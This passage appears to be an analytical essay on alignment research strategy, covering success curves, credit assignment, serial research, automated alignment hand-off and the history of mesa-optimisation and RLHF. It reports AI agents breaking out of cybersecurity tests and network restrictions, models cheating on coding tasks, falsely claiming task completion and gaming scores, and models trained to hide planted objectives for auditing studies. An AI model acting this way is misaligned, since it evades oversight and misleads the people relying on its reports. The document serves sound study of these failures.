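This curve follows if success requires the quality of alignment research to pass some threshold, and uncertainty about that quality has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. In this model, each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of success wherever the threshold lies, so separate pieces of work add up.

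The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by MIRI about a company whose trading drones have almost no protection against fraud. The security expert in the dialogue puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. With a lot of tact she might improve them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would be far more interested in a project that started with a 15% chance. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to about 47%.

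By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity was at the bottom of the curve, and he proposed measuring people's contributions in log-odds so that they would still have something to aim for. Christiano rejected most of his pessimism but liked the measure, because it lets people with very different expectations compare projects. He imagined a major theoretical success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival roughly double in both cases, so the two could agree on how much the research had achieved despite disagreeing about how many percentage points it had taken off the risk.

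However, an engineer who looked only at log-odds would not notice that the work depended on something very unlikely to happen. When success requires both advances, raising e from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the chance of success by 1.2, whatever c is. The gain in log-odds is about 0.2 if c is 0.2, and almost the same if c is 0.002, but the gain in probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. Log-odds are useful for comparing alignment projects, but much less useful for deciding whether to work on something other than alignment.

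Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *Success without dignity* that we are not stuck at the bottom of the curve. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field barely grows and has no surprising insights. Training on human writing might give a model a good grasp of what its supervisors want, so that fairly little reinforcement learning would make it act accordingly. Simple checks might also help a lot, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous. He expects society's handling of the problem to look terrible up close, but thinks flawed measures could still prevent a takeover.

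Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI systems might become far more capable than people very quickly, they might be hard to make capable without giving them dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely, but the combined risk could still be high. If each objection had a 40% chance of being right, they were independent, and any one of them was fatal, all three would be wrong only about 22% of the time. They are probably not independent, and he doesn't think any of them guarantees disaster. His conclusion is modest enough to hold even at 22%, which is well above the bottom of the curve. One of his reasons for hope, that models had received very little reinforcement learning, has weakened because developers have since used much more of it, as he guessed they would.

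He also suspects that believing only a brilliant idea can save us is self-serving for people who would rather do theory than deal with regulators and publicity. Wentworth made the opposite accusation, that researchers flinch away from hard theory. Either accusation may be true of some people, but neither helps us work out where we are on the curve.

Shah admitted that his argument has exceptions. Someone might think there is a 70% chance that things are nearly certain to go well and a 30% chance that they are nearly certain to go badly. If "nearly certain" means 99%, the overall chance of success is about 70%. On a single curve at that height, the small push would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points. Here it raises it by only 0.1, because we are at one end of a curve or the other and don't know which. Shah thought this view too exotic for anyone to hold, but it is roughly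 what people should believe if they give the sharp left turn a modest chance and expect little trouble without it. It would also explain how Ngo could think both that catastrophe is less than 50% likely and that ordinary improvements don't reliably help, a combination that puzzled Shah.

### Credit for a joint result

Researchers who ask whether they are contributing often want to know how much of a result they can take credit for. One measure is counterfactual credit, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contribution. Suppose success required both a conceptual advance and an engineering advance, and both were made. If either had been missing, there would have been no success, so each gets counterfactual credit for the entire result, and the two credits add up to twice what was achieved.

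The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. EA Forum's *Shapley values* loosely defines it as the average of a participant's counterfactual contributions over every way the group could have come together. The concept and the engineering can come together in only two orders. In either order, the first achieves nothing by itself and the second adds the whole result. Each therefore averages half the result, and the two shares add up to the whole.

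When either advance is enough and both arrive, counterfactual credit is too low instead of too high. Removing just one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit for a result they produced. The Shapley value again gives each one half. The same problem arises with harm, because if every team that builds something dangerous says that another team would have built it anyway, nobody seems to have done any damage.

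A researcher can't use either figure to decide what to work on next, because both measure credit for a whole body of work, and a researcher can only add a little to it. Before either advance has arrived, success requires both and has a 0.10 chance. Removing all the engineering or all the conceptual work would reduce that chance to zero, so each has a counterfactual credit of 0.10 and a Shapley value of 0.05. They look equally important, but adding 0.1 to the probability of the conceptual advance still raises the chance of success by 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the probability of the engineering advance raises it by 0.02.

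The Shapley value can give credit even to work that makes no difference. If a second team repeats engineering that the first team is certain to finish, and someone also develops the concept, the concept gets two-thirds of the credit and each engineering team gets one-sixth.

It is better to choose by comparing the outcomes of the possible actions. This is also a counterfactual comparison, but it concerns the next decision rather than a share of past success. It requires forecasting what everyone else will do, and Shah once gave an example of how that can fail. Two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. A donor who thinks only about counterfactual credit prefers the joint project, which appears to be worth 15 because it can't happen without that donor. But the two separate projects produce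 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives the right answer here, since each donor's share is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

The donors could also have solved the problem by talking to each other. Alignment researchers can do this more easily than most people, because the field is small and a few funders see many of the applications. A funder who believes that success requires both advances can look at the whole portfolio and fund whichever part is scarcer, without working out who deserves the credit.

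### Research that extra people cannot speed up

The worked example leaves out time, which Soares considers one of the scarcest resources in alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, he distinguishes serial research, which takes many years no matter how many people work on it, from parallel research, which more people can finish sooner.

He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four serial pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody's work brings AGI two years closer, AGI will arrive before the serial research is finished, even if that work also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel research.

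Soares thinks theoretical work is mostly serial. A new theory may require someone to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and it may take a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, many talented people arriving in the last five years can't complete them. Observing how existing systems behave is much easier to split among many people working at once. So is reading the thoughts of a particular AI system, if good enough tools exist.

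He therefore rejects a common defence of research that makes AI more capable, which is that it advances alignment even more. He thinks such research usually does more harm than good because it uses up serial time to get more parallel work done. The objection applies to much supporting work. For example, a tool for running larger training experiments may help safety researchers but also help their colleagues build the next model sooner.

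In the worked example, whether a project helps can depend on whether success requires both advances or only one. Suppose an engineering project raises e from 0.5 to 0.6 but also brings AGI closer, which leaves less time to develop the concept and lowers c. If success requires both advances, the project does harm overall once c falls from 0.2 to below about 0.167, because 0.167 × 0.6 is about 0.10, the chance of success before the project. If either advance is enough, c could fall to zero and the chance of success would still be 0.60, the same as before the project. Soares's objection is therefore very strong for people who accept his view of the hard part, but weak for people who think engineering might be enough.

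He makes an exception for some abstract research on agents that might also advance capabilities. He considers it more serial than most alignment research and thinks that large successes there would remove a significant part of the real difficulty. He also expects its researchers to be more careful about publishing. The exception is convenient for MIRI, which specialised in this kind of research. He grants that if unusual ideas bring AGI closer at all, they are more likely to bring it much closer, and he does not want everyone to switch to this research.

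Commenters on his post disputed different parts of the argument. One asked for numbers, since nearly everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives, and other effects, such as those on developers' attitudes, may be larger. This commenter cared more about how much time would pass between people roughly understanding how AGI will work and strong superintelligence arriving. They thought doubling that interval might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future, and that keeping working systems close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it. Another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood how it worked, which would make the interval negative.

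Another commenter applied Soares's distinction between serial and parallel research to AGI itself. If building AGI also requires serial research, the commenter argued, alignment researchers can do parallel work on capabilities without bringing AGI closer. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs few years of serial research, if any. Developers have since made a great deal of progress by using more computing power and more training, which money and extra people do speed up, so Soares's position seems stronger here.

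Several commenters doubted that the important work is serial, because engineering usually benefits from extra people, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that nobody yet knows, even in principle, what the engineers should build, and that large numbers of them could help once somebody works that out. Another commenter thought that a practical craft of alignment, without rigorous theory, might be good enough for systems up to a certain level of capability, in which case the 25-year pieces may never be necessary.

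Interpretability complicates the distinction because part of it looks serial. Researchers had to work out how to interpret today's main type of network before many people could apply the method. Some of this work may also require capable enough models. A commenter pointed out that the features in small networks trained on handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those in larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. If so, slowing AI progress could delay some of the serial research it was meant to protect.

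Soares is right that person-years are a poor measure of progress, but his example is persuasive largely because he chose 26 years. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, because the serial research would still finish in time, or if AGI were ten years away, because the research would already be too late. Nobody knows how long the serial work takes, so each lost year probably lowers the chance of finishing in time. Still, someone who believes that alignment needs 25 years of theory and expects AGI in ten should put most of their effort into gaining time or finding a shorter route, because just avoiding work that speeds up AGI won't leave enough time for the theory.

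This is a reason to judge each supporting project separately. A monitor that checks a model's outputs probably does little to bring AGI closer. Scalable oversight is harder to judge. One commenter noted that many of its methods also make models more capable when they work well.

### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 show

If engineering alone can solve alignment, developers' fixes should mostly keep working as models become more capable, and developers should be able to repair the ones that don't. If alignment also requires a concept that nobody has, the fixes should eventually fail in ways that more engineering can't repair. Soares expects a long period of apparent success before the fixes fail, so both views predict some of the same results.

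In developers' tests, models have improved on several measures of alignment, but the effects of OpenAI's midtraining documents faded in unfamiliar settings. Transformer also reports that experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating. These experiments show what a model can do under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

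The incidents of summer 2026 did not depend on an artificial scenario in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its controls, but in September another of its agents got around network restrictions during a training run, and the company paused more of its work.

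Someone who agrees with Leike that developers can improve their safeguards step by step will see failures with identifiable causes. For example, Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and better isolation would have prevented some of the damage. The developers discovered what had happened, stopped work and could try again. Yudkowsky said they would not be able to do that after the first really dangerous failure. Leike still says that a solvable problem is unsolved until people do the work.

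Someone who agrees with Soares will notice that the systems broke out of their tests because doing so helped them with what they were doing, and that no one had to give them a wish to attack anybody. Training had produced models that behaved well in conversation but still caused harm when they acted on their own. On this view, the developers could recover only because the systems were not yet capable enough to prevent it, so the recovery is weak evidence about what would happen with later systems.

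The incidents are evidence that current engineering is worse than developers thought. They are weaker evidence that success requires a new concept. A leaking test environment is an ordinary engineering fault, and the agents' preoccupation with a score fits Redwood Research's explanation that misbehaviour comes from poor incentives in training. There was also no sign of the sudden, general jump in capability that the sharp left turn involves. The September failure counts more against the engineering view than the earlier ones, because it happened after the company had strengthened its controls.

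The incidents should have little effect on which project most researchers choose. Suppose a researcher began the year thinking it equally likely that success requires both advances and that either is enough, and considers the incidents one and a half times as likely if both are required. The probability that both are required then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The engineering project's expected gain falls from 0.05 to 0.044, while the conceptual project's stays at 0.05. For most researchers, that gap is smaller than the difference in their ability at the two kinds of work.

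Repeated tests of the same safeguard would provide better evidence. Developers could record how well it works on the model they designed it for, then apply it unchanged to the next two generations of models. If it kept most of its effect or needed only small repairs, that would support the engineering view. If each generation needed a completely new safeguard that took longer to find than the last, it would be much harder to believe that partial solutions add up.

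## Whether AI systems can finish the work

People today may not have to complete a full alignment proposal themselves. If AI systems become as good at alignment research as the best humans, and people can trust them, the systems could do the remaining work. Researchers call this a hand-off. Shlegeris gave the possibility of a hand-off as one reason to improve methods that he expects to fail eventually.

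### The argument for hand-off

Aligning a superintelligent system may take more research than people can finish in time. A system that only matches the best human researchers should be easier to align, since people can still understand much of what it does. Developers could run many copies of it, each working faster than a person, to find out how to align a slightly more capable system, which would then do the same for its successor. Today's researchers would then have the smaller problem of making the first such systems trustworthy and their output checkable. A monitor or training method that would fail on a superintelligence might be good enough for this, so partial work would contribute directly to solving alignment.

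Leike proposed this in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. The goal was a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called it an "alignment MVP", after the minimal viable product that a start-up releases before its full one. He thought that a complete solution might be beyond what people could work out alone, that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let organisations turn computing power into progress. He also found judging an idea much easier than having one, so a future model could suggest a hundred ideas, or a million, and people would only have to recognise the best one.

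He answered the doubt that people could judge the ideas by arguing that if people can't recognise a good proposal, they can't adopt one written by a human either. This is a good reply if AI systems' mistakes are about as easy to spot as people's, which later critics deny.

He thought the main drawback was that the same system might speed up AI development even more than alignment, because the daily work is similar. He expected developers to automate AI research anyway, in which case an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. Handing research to AI systems could also speed up the serial research that Soares worries about. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person might finish a 25-year project in two and a half years, if it did not have to wait for experiments.

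OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. The team intended to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

### Carlsmith's milestones

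The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan more carefully in a series of essays in 2025. He suggests aiming for intermediate milestones that are easier to reach than a full solution and would help with the rest. One is an alignment MVP, and another is enhanced human labour. Emulating human brains on computers, for example, might supply better researchers who already have human values.

Carlsmith thinks a good outcome depends on three factors:

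- safety progress, or how well people can make more capable systems safe
- risk evaluation, or how well they can judge the danger of a further step
- restraint, or how well they can hold back when a step is too dangerous.

An alignment MVP contributes most directly to safety progress. Restraint is still needed, because even automated research takes time, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush that research while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

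He used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence without help from AI, but he now considers this the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at the level of top humans, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might be able to build the MVP alone even if they could not align a superintelligence alone.

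This shows that the milestone is no harder than the full problem, but not that it is much easier. One commenter was mildly worried about a "shell game" over which work has to come before the milestone and which can wait. A system that does everything an alignment researcher does must judge whether the pieces fit into a workable plan, and a system that can pursue such a plan may already be dangerous. Carlsmith agreed to assume that the system could make and pursue long-term plans, and did not think this changed his argument much. The commenter also suggested that AI systems might be able to seize power before they were any good at alignment research. Carlsmith accepted this possibility but expected systems capable of a takeover to be capable of the research as well.

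He also distinguishes building an alignment MVP from hand-off. People might keep checking the MVP's work for a long time and step in only when they find a problem. Hand-off comes when people can no longer add anything to the safety or quality of the research.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith is most interested in whether people could tell good automated research from bad. He at first sets aside the possibility that the systems are scheming, meaning secretly working toward power. A system that isn't scheming might still flatter its users about their theories or cheat on a test, and its users might not know how to judge its output.

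Alignment research is easiest to check when it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Most experimental work is more like ordinary biology or physics, where people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking this work too, because scientists have a good record of settling such questions with further experiments.

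Carlsmith is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, a term he uses more narrowly than Shimi does. He means research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because experiments and formal proofs don't help much. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because it made predictions that others could test. The category includes long-range forecasting and philosophy, where people have disagreed about the same questions for centuries. It also includes much of the work of identifying new dangers or deciding whether a safety strategy makes sense.

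He proposes automating the experimental research first. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, although he expects superintelligence to require some. Automated experimenters could then look for better ways to check conceptual work. They could study how AI systems behave on tasks people can grade, and use the results to predict behavior on tasks people can't grade. For example, they might train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones to learn how far its ability extends.

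A commenter pointed out that a model might instead learn to produce answers that look good to humans. It would do well on every problem that people could grade but fail on the next level, where an answer can look good and still be wrong. More experiments of the same kind would not reveal this, so Carlsmith's plan also needs tools for looking inside the model.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thinks ordinary science already depends on conceptual insight. He looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release and found two estimates, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers. He thinks one group had wrongly assumed that a chemical is reabsorbed as soon as it leaves the gap between two cells. Someone has to suspect that an experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is, and Wentworth expects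 some current alignment experiments to have this problem.

Carlsmith replied that such a suspicion takes conceptual thinking but isn't conceptual research in his sense, since people could test it once somebody suggested it. Wentworth's objection was about suggestions that nobody makes. People can usually check an automated researcher's answer when it identifies an important idea missing from a paper, but they can't check an answer that nothing is missing, because they would have to rule out everything that anyone might have overlooked. Wentworth says he already has this trouble with language models, which sometimes give positive feedback on a theory of his and omit the confusion that the theory rests on.

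Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty when they ask a system for a better neural network design. They can test the designs it suggests but can't know which ones it missed. He wanted to hear why alignment would be harder than other research, which general pessimism about training methods didn't explain. Wentworth roughly agreed, saying that if current training can't make AI systems good at conceptual work, it probably can't make them good at ordinary science either. He added that the methods that eventually succeed may produce systems quite unlike today's, and Carlsmith thought this was fair.

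The comparison with network design leaves out the consequences of missing something. If the system misses a better design, the developer ends up with a slower model, but if it misses a flaw in a safety argument, the developer may deploy a dangerous model. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest when applied to the final judgement that a system is safe, because that is a claim that nothing important is missing. It is much weaker when applied to a suggested improvement to a monitor.

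Researchers could partly measure this problem by giving an automated reviewer papers with planted conceptual errors and counting how often it reported none. The results would show how much to trust a report of no errors in general, though they would not verify any single report. The test would work only for errors that people already understand.

Carlsmith is also encouraged that companies want to automate many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, because the market should then pay for better ways of evaluating it. A commenter responded with an example in which an AI system gets $100,000 and a promise of reward if its owner can later withdraw $1 billion and a year of checks finds nothing illegal. The owner can wait for the result without understanding the system's business decisions. Companies could automate much of the economy this way without learning to evaluate difficult arguments.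 The method doesn't work for alignment, because an alignment failure would stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith agreed with a similar comment that AI development may be easier to automate than alignment research. That possibility makes restraint more important to the plan than it first appears.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI give the most detailed version of this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They also assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. They worry that the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, could look convincing and still be badly wrong.

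They expect people to find errors in AI research harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers might not look for them. For example, an AI system might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it was taking a test. Later arguments may also use ideas that no human can follow.

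Even if every paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Suppose ten tests each detect a scheming model half the time and never flag one that isn't scheming, and people initially put the chance of scheming at 50%. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would always pass them if so. The chance that it is scheming is then about 9%. Another hundred tests built on that assumption would hardly change the figure, but one test that didn't depend on it might. Automated researchers could produce hundreds of papers in a week, but if they are copies of one model, they are likely to share assumptions.

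Bowkis and colleagues give stronger evidence that AI systems make mistakes than that nobody can find those mistakes. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. People caught these cases, but the problem of shared assumptions can arise even when AI systems are honest and careful, and it already affects human researchers. It is a good reason to have people, or at least very different AI systems, challenge the assumptions behind a safety assessment instead of adding more evidence of the same kind.

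### What automated researchers did in 2026

AI systems have had their best results so far on problems that already have a metric to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, in small open models. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose and test training methods, and share their results. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

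The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). A model that went from 60% to 70% would get 0.25. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not make up for no improvement on one test by doing well on the others.

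For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly reduced the fault in longer conversations run with Petri. When the agents had only one test to improve, their results did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on people having built several good tests for each fault.

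Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the model without making it less capable. However, the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. The comparison shows that repeated trials beat a single untested guess, but it does not show that the agents had better judgement. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest either. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a researcher.

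Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten faults, while the released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small example of one model helping to align a stronger one, as hand-off requires. However, people had chosen the faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

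The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, trying to score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

AI systems did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not look up. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference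 reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

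Wentworth's objection appeared here on a small scale. One automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that others criticised severely, and both agents gave its approval too much weight. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, which was correct, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test it on, so they can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

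The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models. Still, both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain the difference in results better than the model does. The agents did well when people had already decided what counted as success and badly when they had to decide for themselves.

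OpenAI's account of its own work fits this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, working on alignment as well as on AI in general. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's research organisation records 3.1 days of work by agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents were still doing less work than the people. Agents now help with most stages of research but rarely do high-level planning, and people still set priorities and assess results.

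These measurements, which the company made itself, show how much work agents do but not how much of it is correct. They also don't separate alignment research from research that makes models more capable. They are good evidence that AI systems are taking over the execution of research, but little evidence about whether anyone could hand over the final judgement of safety to them.

### What hand-off would do to the value of human work

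Handing alignment work over to AI systems can fail visibly, when the systems report that they can't find a way to align their successors. People would then know that they had to stop or find another approach. It can also fail without anyone noticing, when the systems produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. Research on checking the systems' work is valuable partly because it can expose this second kind of failure.

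| Human work | If hand-off succeeds | If hand-off fails |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI researchers honest and their output checkable | Gains most, because success depends on it | Still valuable if it exposes the failure in time |
| Building varied tests for known faults | Gains, because agents need something to improve | Helps with current models, but may give false confidence about later ones |
| Refining training methods against those tests | Loses, because agents can do it cheaply | Keeps some value as a stopgap |
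| Working out what would count as good evidence of safety | Gains before hand-off, then loses | Gains, because people must judge the evidence themselves |
| Theory that will take decades | Loses, because AI systems would probably finish first | Gains, but only if restraint provides the decades |
| Policy that makes restraint possible | Gains, by providing time to do hand-off carefully | Gains most, because little else would prevent a disaster |

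AI systems most clearly reduce the value of research on methods like those in the study by Chen and colleagues. Someone who spends a year finding a slightly better way to reduce flattery in a small model is competing with agents that can try 150 methods in two days. The same person could contribute more by finding a fault that has no test yet, or by showing that an existing test measures the wrong thing.

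Conceptual researchers have less reason to worry about being replaced soon, since Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest at the judgement that conceptual work requires. But the usefulness of a theoretical result depends on when it arrives. Before hand-off, people will need a clear account of what would make a safety assessment trustworthy so that they can decide whether to go ahead. A complete theory of agency that arrives 20 years later would help only if hand-off had failed and developers had waited.

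Human research may also help AI systems learn to do the work. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to grade the results. A researcher who replied to Leike's proposal thought the best argument for people continuing to do alignment research was that doing so might be a great way to automate it. That applies most to conceptual work, where no score can replace an expert's opinion. A theorist who records why an idea failed, and what would have revealed the mistake earlier, gives people and AI systems more to learn from than one who publishes only the ideas that survived.

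## What became of earlier conceptual and partial work

Alignment research is now old enough for people to check what some of its early ideas led to. Companies use some of these ideas to train and test their models. Other work solved a theoretical problem, though no developer was waiting for the solution. Researchers still disagree about whether the most widely used method made the world safer.

### Hidden objectives, from a definition to an audit

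Developers may reward an AI system for one thing and end up with a system that pursues another. The standard vocabulary for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper that MIRI supported and that reports no experiments. It first distinguishes what something is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

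Training searches through the possible settings of a neural network. It might find a network that does some searching of its own, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimiser. Nobody writes that network's objective directly. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

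Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean matching the learned objective to the rewarded one, and "outer alignment" to mean matching the rewarded objective to what the developers want. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the rewarded objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other goal.

Researchers later built models with such faults on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three teams succeeded.

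People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents as the auditors. The agents found a planted goal, and the company was using them to help audit Claude 4. Anthropic has since tested its audits in another blind game, for which it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. It did not train these models to evade detection, so they are easier to detect than the system Hubinger and colleagues feared.

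AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing methods. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another always flatters the user. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator included the right answer in 35.5% of its attempts. On the hardest models to audit, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

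The conceptual work visibly influenced this experiment. Many of the models readily revealed their planted behaviour when asked, and the researchers trained them not to because a more capable model might hide its misalignment. They cite Carlsmith's 2023 analysis of scheming when explaining this choice. Without any theory, someone would surely still have noticed models exploiting their rewards, but perhaps nobody would have spent months training models to keep it secret.

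The audits don't test the 2019 theory. An investigator looks for a pattern of behaviour, and a model can favour one country without doing any internal search. The experimenters also plant the behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about objectives that arise without anyone intending them. They admitted that they didn't know whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal. Auditors can use the distinction between the rewarded objective and the learned one without answering that question, and they didn't need a full alignment proposal to use it. Soares could still say that finding planted faults in present models doesn't address the hard part of alignment.

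### Human feedback and the price of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has had far more practical influence than any definition. Researchers once worried about how to write human values into a formal reward. With this method, developers instead take the reward from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. The method became the main way to make language models follow instructions, and one forum user counts it as progress that everybody now takes this for granted.

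Christiano first wrote about the method in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He considered starting with feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project on language models finished in 2019, and a later team put the method into products.

Paul Christiano never expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to be enough on its own. He wanted to build amplification on top of it, and his colleague Geoffrey Irving wanted to build debate. Both approaches require a model to learn from judgements that are expensive to collect, and most researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 considered this impractical. The work therefore needed a rough idea of what should come next, though neither man had a full proposal.

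Critics mainly argued that the method made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer, and that it hid problems by training models to avoid whatever looked bad. Christiano answered both criticisms in early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched. He argued that safety researchers account for a small part of AI progress, and that companies would have adopted the method once it mattered commercially. Holding it back, he added, might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. On hidden problems, he replied that researchers can still train models without the method, and that a working system lets them study how models mislead their overseers instead of guessing.

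Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and owed most of its success to human feedback. Christiano attributed more of that success to the free chat interface and to the public's surprise at how much language models had improved. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean the method accounted for at least four to eight of those weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that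 all his own work on feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

These numbers are opinions, and the best natural experiment didn't show which were right. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became aggressive towards users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that products needed the method. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without the method did not. OpenAI found that raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a much larger one that wasn't, which somewhat supports Habryka, at least on how useful the method was.

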